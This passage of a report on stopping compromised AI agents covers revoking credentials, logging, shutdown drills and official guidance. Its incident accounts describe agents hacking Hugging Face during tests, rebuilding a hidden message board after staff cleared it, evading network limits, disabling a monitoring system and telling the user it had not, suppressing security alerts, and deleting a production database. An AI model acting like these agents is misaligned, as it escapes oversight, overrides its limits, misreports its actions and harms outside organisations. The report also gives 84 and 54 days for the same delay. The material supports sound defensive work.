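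| UK test range, July 2026 | Outside accounts and services | Up to three days | Runs stopped and machines isolated within about an hour | The institute running the test |

**Salesloft Drift.** Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Thieves took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a customer database provider. Google's threat researchers dated the thefts to 8–18 August 2025. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the connection.

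This was close to a central switch, because one decision cut off the thieves' access at every customer, but it covered only Salesforce. Google soon found that tokens for other services connected to Drift had leaked too, including some for email. The thieves had also searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, and each customer had to find and replace its own exposed credentials.

No single company could cancel all the keys in the OpenCode breach because they belonged to the customers. OpenCode is an agent for software developers, and its Console service stores a team's API keys for model providers so that individual members never handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that OpenCode confirmed the breach on 17 October, a day after it happened. An intruder had reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down.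 OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked an outside provider. It connected the breach to a large-scale distillation attack, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers.

Like a gateway, such a service helps an organisation stop its own agents from one place. Once the keys have leaked, it can block the agents but not the thief, who can use the keys directly with the model provider. OpenCode notified the providers, but customers still had to work out which keys they had ever stored, including those added by other administrators.

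Safeguard, a security company, advised customers to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, and to test afterwards that the old ones no longer worked. Replacing first keeps customers' programs running but gives whoever stole the old keys more time to use them. A company that can tolerate an interruption should probably revoke first.

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, and for about two hours employees could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The agent had a valid identity and passed the company's identity checks, which do not test whether advice is sound. Disabling the agent wouldn't have closed the exposure, because a person had made the change that caused it.

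Some agent actions finish before anyone could use a kill switch. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how, in May, an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user. Narrower permissions or a backup the agent couldn't reach would have helped, but faster revocation would not have.

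### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The incident was therefore a malfunction for OpenAI and an attack for Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests measured hacking ability and the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents were meant to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from each other.

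On 10 July an agent gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face's servers and had collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud accounts. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

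Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It then removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the compromised credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. But it did not know which language model the agents ran on or who was running them, so it could cancel the credentials it had issued but could not stop the agents. OpenAI could stop them but had not yet connected them to the intrusion.

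Meanwhile the agents returned to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. That day an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident, and the next day they disclosed OpenAI's part in it. OpenAI said no customer data was affected.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, a security team opened an incident after the agents caused an outage. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or its significance. By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet.

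Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that some early signals could, with hindsight, have led to an earlier response. OpenAI owned the agents, the servers and the models, so it could have stopped the runs at any time. Its difficulty in July, like the wholesaler's in the second version, was that the people with the authority to act didn't know what they were dealing with.

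The UK's AI Security Institute had an easier task that month because it ran the agents itself, so it had one list of runs, one set of machines and no outside owner to find. It was testing agents from two companies on a simulated network, and it reports that they took 19 actions beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Most came from a single line of activity by one agent. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. Detection may have taken up to three days, but OpenAI reports that these steps contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection.

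Organisations affected by another company's AI agent depend on that company to notice. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Australian authorities said that the agent had not accessed personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and its review will take several months.

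### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how its staff respond to alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new procedure:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces, and pass possible concerns to automated investigators.
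2. The investigators examine the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.
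4. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The procedure covers training and testing with tools for models at or above the level of Sol, one of OpenAI's recent models. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

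Under the rule, responders no longer need proof of harm to pause an agent. The rule also limits the time spent deciding, which is one part of the exposure window between an agent's first wrong action and its last. If both 30-minute periods run in full, an agent can continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI has not said how often the rule leads to pauses over false alarms, the main drawback of such a default.

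On 20 September, an agent in training found a way around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mediafax. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer started work three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, and later revised its response procedures.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said in its headline that the "kill switch failed". The timings alone don't establish whether a mechanism broke or people took too long to use it. If the 30-minute rule had applied, the teams should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot.

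The rule applies only to highest-priority alerts, so it depends on the monitoring system rating each incident correctly. OpenAI found that its system had not given every case like the September one the expected severity. Reviewers had also misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they assumed it had not reached the outside service, although it had sent requests there. A company that adopts a similar rule should check samples of its lower-priority alerts, or the deadline may never start for incidents that were rated too low.

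### Evidence after a shutdown

If investigators ask an agent what it did, its answer can be wrong, because it is just more text from the model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*, a Turkish news report, describes an Astra agent that removed a monitoring system while revising software on 6 October, then told its user that it had not. Three days earlier, a Sol agent blocked automatic alerts to the security team because it took a user's instruction not to send messages as covering them. OpenAI put neither case in its highest-priority category, and neither run stopped automatically.

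Records of a model's reasoning are more useful than its later explanations, because the agent produced them while it was choosing what to do. OpenAI used them to establish that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to their test questions. Even these records show what the model wrote, which may differ from what its calls did. Investigators need logs that other systems made and that the agent could not edit:

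| Question | Where to look | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens did the agent obtain, and when? | Identity provider | It has no record of API keys that it didn't issue |
| What did the agent change? | Each system it acted on | The entry may name only a shared account |
| What did it try to do and fail? | Gateway, if it logs rejected calls | Calls by other routes are missing |
| Where did data go? | Network logs | They usually show the destination and volume, but not the content |
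| What had the agent read before it made a choice? | The host program's record of the model's inputs and outputs | The record exists only if someone turned it on beforehand |

In the second version of the wholesaler's incident, the first two rows are nearly empty. The accounting log records the agent's drafts under finance-batch, along with everything else that account did. The responders can still pick out the agent's drafts by time and by the server that sent each request, but this took half an hour during the incident and will take longer for a full investigation.

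Hugging Face had better records. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and from this reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face still could not identify the operator from the log, because that evidence was at OpenAI.

Saul says that customers often lack records of prompts, answers and agents' decisions, and that investigators won't have logs that nobody collected before the incident. Privacy is one reason these records may be missing, and Microsoft notes that companies need to reconcile privacy-minded logging settings with what investigators need. The invoice agent's prompts contain bank details and the text of emails, so keeping them indefinitely would create a new risk.

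Retention periods should also reflect how long detection takes. Many of the companies surveyed took a day or more, and detection took much longer in the Australian case. With a 30-day limit, the portal's operator would have deleted its record of the June access 24 days before OpenAI discovered that access.

A hurried shutdown can destroy evidence. Ending the invoice agent's program erases whatever it held only in memory, which may include the malicious invoice text, its current plan and its list of sub-agents. Many companies run agents in temporary computing environments whose files are deleted at shutdown. Deleting the agent's directory entry instead of disabling it can leave identifiers in the logs that investigators can no longer match to a name.

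Rebuilding a system before copying it can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's team rebuilt the affected service in early July, and the rebuild cleared the agents' message board, whose importance the team's leaders did not yet understand. OpenAI's later timeline includes a message from 12 May, so at least some of the record survived elsewhere.

Responders can often stop the agent from acting and still keep the evidence. They can revoke its tokens and block its network access first, then freeze the program, copy its memory and files, and end it last. On a server that the wholesaler controls, this might take a few extra minutes. That delay is reasonable if the agent is drafting payments that a person still has to release. If it is sending out customer data by a route the responders haven't found, they should end the program at once and accept the loss of evidence.

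Saul warns that killing an agent can also corrupt data in the systems that depend on it, so investigators may struggle to separate the effects of the attack from those of the shutdown. They should record the exact time and method of each step they take.

### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents involving AI agents. The NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.

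According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

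The Hugging Face intrusion fits the definition from OpenAI's side. The thefts from Salesloft and OpenCode don't, because no agent departed from its task. The wholesaler's incident doesn't either, because the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions, and the agencies count that as instructed. A company that responded only to incidents that fit this definition would ignore the kind of attack that many users of agents worry about most. Working out whether an incident fits may also take days, so responders should contain the agent first and classify the incident later.

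The ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Those that bear most directly on stopping an agent ask organisations to:

- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, and expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently;
- shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents;
- revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any route by which it could return;
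- keep tamper-resistant, timestamped logs that are sufficient to reconstruct the agent's actions, including the calls that a control rejected;
- have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family;
- confirm that monitoring, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover monitoring outages and tampering. Such a policy would have been relevant to OpenAI's two October cases, in which agents interfered with monitoring and kept running. Replaying an incident against the improved controls would test whether the fix works. In early July, OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing the faults it knew about, and within days the agents found other routes to the internet.

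The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure, so that an intruding agent finds nothing left over from earlier runs, but it also recommends that organisations preserve environments for investigation. An operator can do both only if it copies each environment before the automatic clean-up.

### What NIST's workshop found

The practices followed the May workshop where Saul spoke. More than 400 people took part, and NIST summarised the workshop in Internal Report 8621, which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also said that responders need to see which AI systems are running, know which vendor is responsible for what and have access to useful evidence. NIST concluded that response procedures written for conventional software may be incomplete for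 AI.

These findings closely match the wholesaler's second version. The responders spent 40 minutes identifying the program and finding someone to take responsibility for it, and then needed a supplier and a model provider to revoke two of the five keys. A faster detector would not have shortened either step. Saul's slides give the more specific advice on revocation, which is to list each machine credential with its owner and test the procedure for withdrawing it.

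NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, with one part on attacks on AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also intends to examine how logging should change. Until that work is finished, companies that only use agents have the October practices and the older general guidance to go by.

### Do the practices neglect the victims?

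Ariel Parnes, who co-founded a security company, objects that NIST's practices for rogue AI agents address AI laboratories and leave out identity logs (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, 2026). An attacked organisation would need these records of logins and issued tokens to trace an agent. A security company benefits when organisations worry about this, but in both the Hugging Face and Australian cases an outside organisation had to protect itself from someone else's agent.

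The complaint about laboratories concerns something the publishers did not intend the guidance to do. Its title refers to training and evaluation, and CISA says it is aimed at organisations working with highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The guidance also gives victims some help by recommending that laboratories notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own responders.

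That help arrives only after the laboratory has noticed. The Australian government waited 84 days, whereas a bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. An organisation with good login records might have found the agent sooner without that help.

The objection about identity logs is stronger. According to the National Law Review, the evidence to preserve includes model weights, sandbox and network logs, reasoning traces and rejected tool calls, which a laboratory investigating its own agent would look at first. The list does not include logins or token requests. The guidance does call for revoking accessed credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says it also refers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But responders can revoke only the credentials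 they know the agent accessed, and the identity provider's log is often the best record of those.

The omission may matter more in future. The practices can also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If the wholesaler's insurer adopted them as a checklist, the wholesaler could complete it with detailed records of the model's reasoning and still not know who can cancel the key to its stock system.

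## Practices that close the gaps, and what official guidance asks

Seven practices would close most of the gaps: finding the agents, assigning owners, replacing borrowed and fixed credentials, routing calls through a gateway that can refuse them, shortening token life, connecting revocation to every system, and rehearsing the shutdown. Most of them depend on an earlier one. A company has to find an agent before it can assign an owner, and it needs an owner who knows what the agent's credentials are used for before it replaces them. A gateway can block one agent only if that agent identifies itself separately. Shortening token life does not restrict an agent that holds a permanent key.

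A company does not need to finish each practice for every agent before starting the next. It makes more sense to apply all seven within weeks to any agent that can move money or delete records, and leave the price-list agent for later.

### Finding agents and naming their owners

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal running agents that aren't registered, and registered agents that have stopped and should lose their access.

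Every discovery method misses some kinds of agent, so the company also has to test its searches. The security team can plant harmless agents and count how many the searches find. For example, it might plant five each of four kinds: agents connected through OAuth consent, no-code agents, desktop products, and home-made scripts with an API key. Suppose the searches find nearly all of the first three kinds but only one of the five scripts. If the team knows of 12 real scripts, a detection rate of one in five suggests that about 60 exist. But five is a small sample, and a true rate of one in two or one in twenty could easily give the same result, so the real number might be 24 or 240. Even so, the team now knows to look for scripts next.

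Discovery requires licences and staff time, and scanning employees' computers raises privacy questions that the company should settle first. Planted agents are no use for agents inside a supplier's product, such as the refund agent in the customer-service system, so somebody has to ask the supplier about those.

In the badly prepared version of the wholesaler's incident, the responders took ten minutes to find out that the agent's developer had left. A directory may also name an owner who has left, so the wholesaler should write to each owner to ask what the agent is for and what else would stop if it were switched off that night. It can treat anyone who does not reply within a week as a missing owner. Answers to the second question would fill the gap Saul described by telling responders which part of the business will fail when they revoke a credential.

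Assigning owners costs little, but people may resist taking responsibility for software they cannot inspect. Pairing a business sponsor with a technical owner, as Entra does, makes that responsibility easier to accept. Neither can stop the agent, however, unless the company also gives them a way to do so.

### Replacing borrowed and fixed credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. NIST adds that the agent's credentials and rights should be bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. Together, these practices let a log identify both the agent and its operator, instead of showing only finance-batch or only the clerk.

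For a routine replacement, the safest order is to create the new credential, move the agent to it, and watch the old credential's log until only known programs still use it. For finance-batch, the wholesaler should watch the log for at least a month, because the supplier statements run monthly. It can then change the shared password and give the new one only to the programs that need it. To check the replacement, someone tries the old password or key and confirms that the system refuses it.

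A short-lived token still works for anyone who copies it before it expires. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth that ties a token to the program that requested it:

1. The agent's host creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short message with the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token.
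3. With every call, the host sends the token and a newly signed message that names the address it is calling.
4. The receiving system checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce the signed message that DPoP requires. The receiving system has to support DPoP, and it does not help if the attacker controls the host.

This is probably the most laborious practice because developers have to change each agent's code or settings. Some old software accepts only a fixed key, which the wholesaler then has to put in a gateway. New credentials also leave excessive permissions in place unless someone trims them at the same time.

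### A point that can refuse calls

The six agencies describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support requests and looks up account details. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent keeps relying on those initial permission decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

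The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend a central policy decision for each action. An enforcement point, such as a gateway, holds the agent's call and sends a request to a decision point, separate software that applies the current policy and allows or denies the request. At the wholesaler, the request might be for the invoice agent, acting for the clerk, to draft a payment of £400 to the account on file for this supplier. If an administrator blocked the agent a second earlier, the decision point denies the request. NIST mentions AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that standardises these requests so that a company can use enforcement and decision software from different vendors.

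Two test calls show whether a gateway controls an agent's access to a tool. A tester first makes a forbidden call through the gateway, which should refuse it, then makes the same call directly to the tool from the agent's machine. The second call matters more, because if it succeeds, the agent can bypass the gateway whenever that is easier.

According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the authorisation software company Permit.io, operating policies as a live service is harder than writing them. If that service goes down, the organisation must choose, as described earlier, between refusing every call and accepting unchecked ones.

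For agents, outages at the decision point matter more than the delay it adds. If each decision takes 20 milliseconds, the invoice agent's 20 calls a minute are delayed by 0.4 seconds in total, far less than the time the model takes to choose them. But a decision point that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and if the company refuses calls it cannot check, every agent behind that point stops for those hours. The six agencies favour fail-safe defaults, with agents stopping and passing uncertain cases to a person.

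They also advise denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. This works only for systems behind an enforcement point, so an unlisted agent that reaches a service by another route keeps its access.

### Shorter tokens

On 15 September 2026, NIST and CISA finalised Interagency Report 8587 on protecting signed tokens. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that access tokens should last no more than an hour and that services must reject expired ones. Many current tokens last longer. The Cross App Access draft's examples use a token that lasts a day, and Microsoft's tokens can last up to 28 hours where its revocation signals work.

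An hour is a long token lifetime for an agent, since the invoice agent could make 1,200 calls in the hour after someone decides to stop it. Five minutes is better for any agent that can change records. Shorter lifetimes create more traffic and more dependence on the identity provider. A company with 240 agents would make 2,880 token requests an hour instead of 240.

A tester can check token lifetimes by keeping a token until it expires and then presenting it to each system. Logging tokens to read their expiry times would be a bad way to check, because the report forbids writing tokens to logs.

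Short token lifetimes do not protect against forgery. An identity provider signs its tokens with a secret key, and anyone who steals the key can make tokens for any agent or person, with any expiry time. Mascellino describes two such cases behind the report. In 2020, attackers who had compromised a Microsoft login service forged assertions and bypassed multifactor authentication at thousands of organisations. In the other, foreign attackers obtained a signing key meant for consumer accounts, forged tokens that business and government systems accepted, and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

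Disabling an agent at the identity provider would not stop a forged token, because the provider never issued it. The company or its cloud provider has to replace the signing key, every service must then stop trusting the old key, and legitimate users and agents need new tokens. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* says the report recommends using a signing key for no more than 90 days in high-impact systems and preferably less than a year elsewhere. The report also recommends that each service check the signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before granting access. Checking the key correctly would have stopped the forged email tokens.

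### Revocation that reaches every system

The same report describes how identity providers and connected services can share revocation status and signals to end sessions. Biometric Update notes that it also acknowledges that a token cannot always be revoked across all systems when a service can validate it without contacting a central service.

The wholesaler therefore needs a list showing how to end an agent's access to each system it uses. A system may receive revocation signals, check each token with the authorisation server, or accept calls only through the gateway. If it does none of these, the list should name the person who can delete the account or key and give a phone number that works at night.

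Outside suppliers make this difficult. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the report makes cloud providers responsible for issuing tokens securely and customers responsible for configuring access. Both must help revoke access and share security signals. A customer has the most influence over a supplier's part in this before signing a contract. If the wholesaler's contract for the old stock system had promised revocation within 30 minutes, the stolen key might have worked until about 11:00 instead of 15:00. Some suppliers will refuse such a term, and connecting the others takes engineering work.

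A company can also automate part of the response with rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. For instance, the accounting system could withdraw the invoice agent's right to draft payments after five drafts to an account that is not on file. In the invented incident, that rule would have acted long before the clerk noticed the problem at 09:30. The rule would also stop the agent if a large supplier changed banks and sent five invoices on the same morning, but a person can resolve that false alarm in minutes.

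Revocation does not reach what the agent has already done or copied.

### A shutdown drill

The six agencies recommend that organisations develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise, but they do not specify a test. The following drill would suit the wholesaler.

The drill needs a test agent enrolled like the invoice agent, with the same kind of identity, token lifetime and gateway, and access to the same systems. Its permissions cover only dummy records, such as a fictitious supplier and an empty mailbox. A fixed script should make one harmless call from the agent to each system every ten seconds, because a model might make the calls irregularly and spoil the timings. The agent also starts a sub-agent and schedules a job for the next day, since either might still run after the agent is stopped.

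1. An observer writes down every system and credential that the shutdown should reach, and does not show the list to the staff on duty.
2. The observer starts the agent and confirms that every system accepts its calls. Otherwise a call that never worked would later look like a successful revocation.
3. The observer reports a symptom to the person on duty, as the clerk would: strange payment drafts from an unfamiliar source.
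4. The person on duty finds the agent, decides to stop it and gives the order. The observer notes the time of the decision and of the order.
5. The script keeps trying to call every system for at least 24 hours, or for the longest token lifetime if that is greater. If the shutdown ended the agent's program, the observer runs the script with the same credentials on another machine.
6. Meanwhile, the observer tries to regain access by using the agent's refresh token, presenting a copied access token and calling services directly with any API key.
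7. Afterwards, the observer searches each system's own log for calls it accepted after the order, including calls from the sub-agent and the scheduled job.
8. Staff restore the agent, check that its logs and memory survived, and delete the dummy records.

These invented results show why the drill has to check every system:

| System | What should stop the agent | Last call accepted after the order | Calls accepted |
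|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Revocation signal | 40 seconds | 4 |
| Accounting system | Five-minute token | 4 minutes 50 seconds | 29 |
| Delivery service | One-hour token | 58 minutes | 348 |
| Old stock system | Gateway that holds the key | Still accepting after 24 hours, from a copy of the key in an old settings file | 8,640 |

The wholesaler should report the slowest result, not the average. Here that is more than 24 hours, and deleting the copied key would improve it far more than a faster signal to the mailbox. The observer should also record:

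- the time from the report to the decision, and from the decision to the order;
- any system or credential that was missing from the list;
- the number of people and outside companies who had to act;
- any other program that stopped by mistake;
- the time it took to restore the agent.

It seems sensible to announce the first drill and keep later ones secret from the staff on duty. At least one drill should simulate an identity provider outage, so that staff have to use their second way of stopping the agent. Repeating the drill every few months, and whenever an agent gains access to a new system, would catch an extra API key that had made a managed agent unmanaged without anyone noticing. The test agent only has to be built once, and each drill would probably take a few people most of a day, including the search of the logs.

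The drill does not measure detection, because the observer reports the problem. The test agent also makes no effort to hide, whereas the agents in OpenAI's July incident rebuilt their message board after staff had cleared it. No business process relies on the test agent, so stopping it can't reveal everything that would fail if the real one were stopped. To find that out, the wholesaler has to switch off the invoice agent itself, at a quiet hour and with its sponsor's agreement.

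### What the official guidance covers

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked for comments on their concept paper between 5 February and 2 April 2026. They proposed building example systems in a laboratory with commercial products, and their questions included how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP, they are considering Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, data and policies as a single graph and can update policies when an event occurs. That might suit an agent whose rights should shrink as soon as something suspicious happens.

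The project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It would help the wholesaler with its invoice agent, but not an organisation in Hugging Face's position, which had to deal with someone else's agent.

In a separate request for information, NIST asked about the security of agents in general. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents' most frequent requests included agent identity with limited credentials, least privilege, and a policy layer that enforces rules deterministically, so the same call always gets the same answer. The request closest to a kill switch was monitoring of running agents with rollback.

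The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which shaped the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and they call for a record that the agent cannot alter.

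NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples but is still taking comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE). The page does not yet include build instructions.

The five-country advice is more detailed and stricter. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out the wholesaler's invoice agent, which handles bank details. It is also hard to reconcile with NIST's project, whose possible uses include agents that take security actions and agents that help deploy software. Booth and colleagues themselves note that the security use carries elevated risk. CISA and the NSA,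 which co-wrote the five-country advice, are US agencies like NIST, so an American company can find official support for both positions.

The agencies also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The wholesaler should consider using an ordinary script for its invoices. If most arrive in a standard format, the script could match them to orders, and the agent would need access only to the exceptions.

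### What is binding, and on whom

| Document | Legal force | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper and design tenets | None | Nobody |
| Interagency Report 8587 on tokens | Voluntary, unless a policy or agreement makes it mandatory | Agencies and suppliers subject to such a policy or agreement |
| Five-country advice on agents | None | Nobody |
| October 2026 key practices on agent incidents | Voluntary | Nobody |
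| NIS2 Directive | Binding through each EU country's national law | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| EU AI Act, stop function | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| EU AI Act, duty to suspend use | Binding from the same dates | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch. Under Article 14, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure, and so that they halt in a safe state. For an agent, that would presumably rule out leaving a payment half-finished, since somebody might later repeat it. The article does not mention credentials, so a supplier could arguably comply with a button that ends the agent's program but leaves its tokens and sub-agents active, although that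 would be a poor kill switch.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that cannot stop an agent promptly would struggle to meet this duty. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, longer than the 54 days that passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion into the Australian health portal.

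These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably in neither group, though an agent that ranked the wholesaler's job applicants would be in the first.

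The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, applies in countries that have written it into national law. Article 21 requires organisations to manage their security risks, and the minimum measures include access control policies, asset management, incident handling and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. The directive does not mention AI agents, but an access control policy covers an agent with access to company systems like any other software. A shutdown drill is one way to show that the measures work. The listed sectors include energy, transport, banking, health and food distribution, so the directive would normally cover a food wholesaler of this size in an EU country, but probably not a furniture wholesaler.

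A 2024 implementing regulation is more specific for cloud providers, managed service providers and certain other digital businesses. It requires unique identities for systems as well as users, access rights based on least privilege, and a register of the rights granted. It permits identities shared by several people only where necessary, with explicit approval and documentation. A managed service provider that ran its agents on an undocumented shared account would struggle to defend that to a regulator.

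### Approval fatigue

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an agent's actions, but people can stop reading the requests. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals who have a stolen password send login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" even with no attacker involved.

The invoice agent's workload supports the objection. If the clerk spent ten seconds on each of its 1,200 calls an hour, checking one hour's work would take three hours and twenty minutes. Approval also creates a risk. MCP's elicitation feature allows the user to be asked for more information during a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to request passwords. The protocol's rules warn against using it for sensitive information.

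The remedy is to ask people for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter. Some model providers offer what NIST calls flight plans, in which a person approves the planned actions in advance instead of one at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both agents and a person approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents offers less protection if they use the same model or read the same malicious invoice, since one hidden instruction could mislead them all.

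The wholesaler can measure fatigue by planting requests that staff should refuse. If the clerk approves eight out of ten, the approval step gives little protection. Human judgement is better used when releasing payments, because there are far fewer payments than calls and a different person releases them. Permissions and revocation keep working when everyone is tired, so a company should not use approval as a substitute for either.

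### What permissions cannot control

Several readers who commented on NIST's post about agent identity made a different objection, that permissions determine what an agent can reach but not what it does there. In an example from the six agencies, a company lets an agent install security patches and grants it write access to the whole file system. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

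The example supports the objection, but better permissions would have prevented the harm. Under delegation, the agent could have used only the rights that both it and the insider held, and those would not have included deleting logs. The agencies also recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, regardless of who instructs them.

Permissions can also describe an action more precisely than the usual scopes do. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, let a program request a token with structured details of the action. The wholesaler could use them for the single-payment token described earlier. The accounting system can then refuse any request that falls outside those details, so much of what looks like a matter of the agent's conduct becomes a matter of what it has permission to do.

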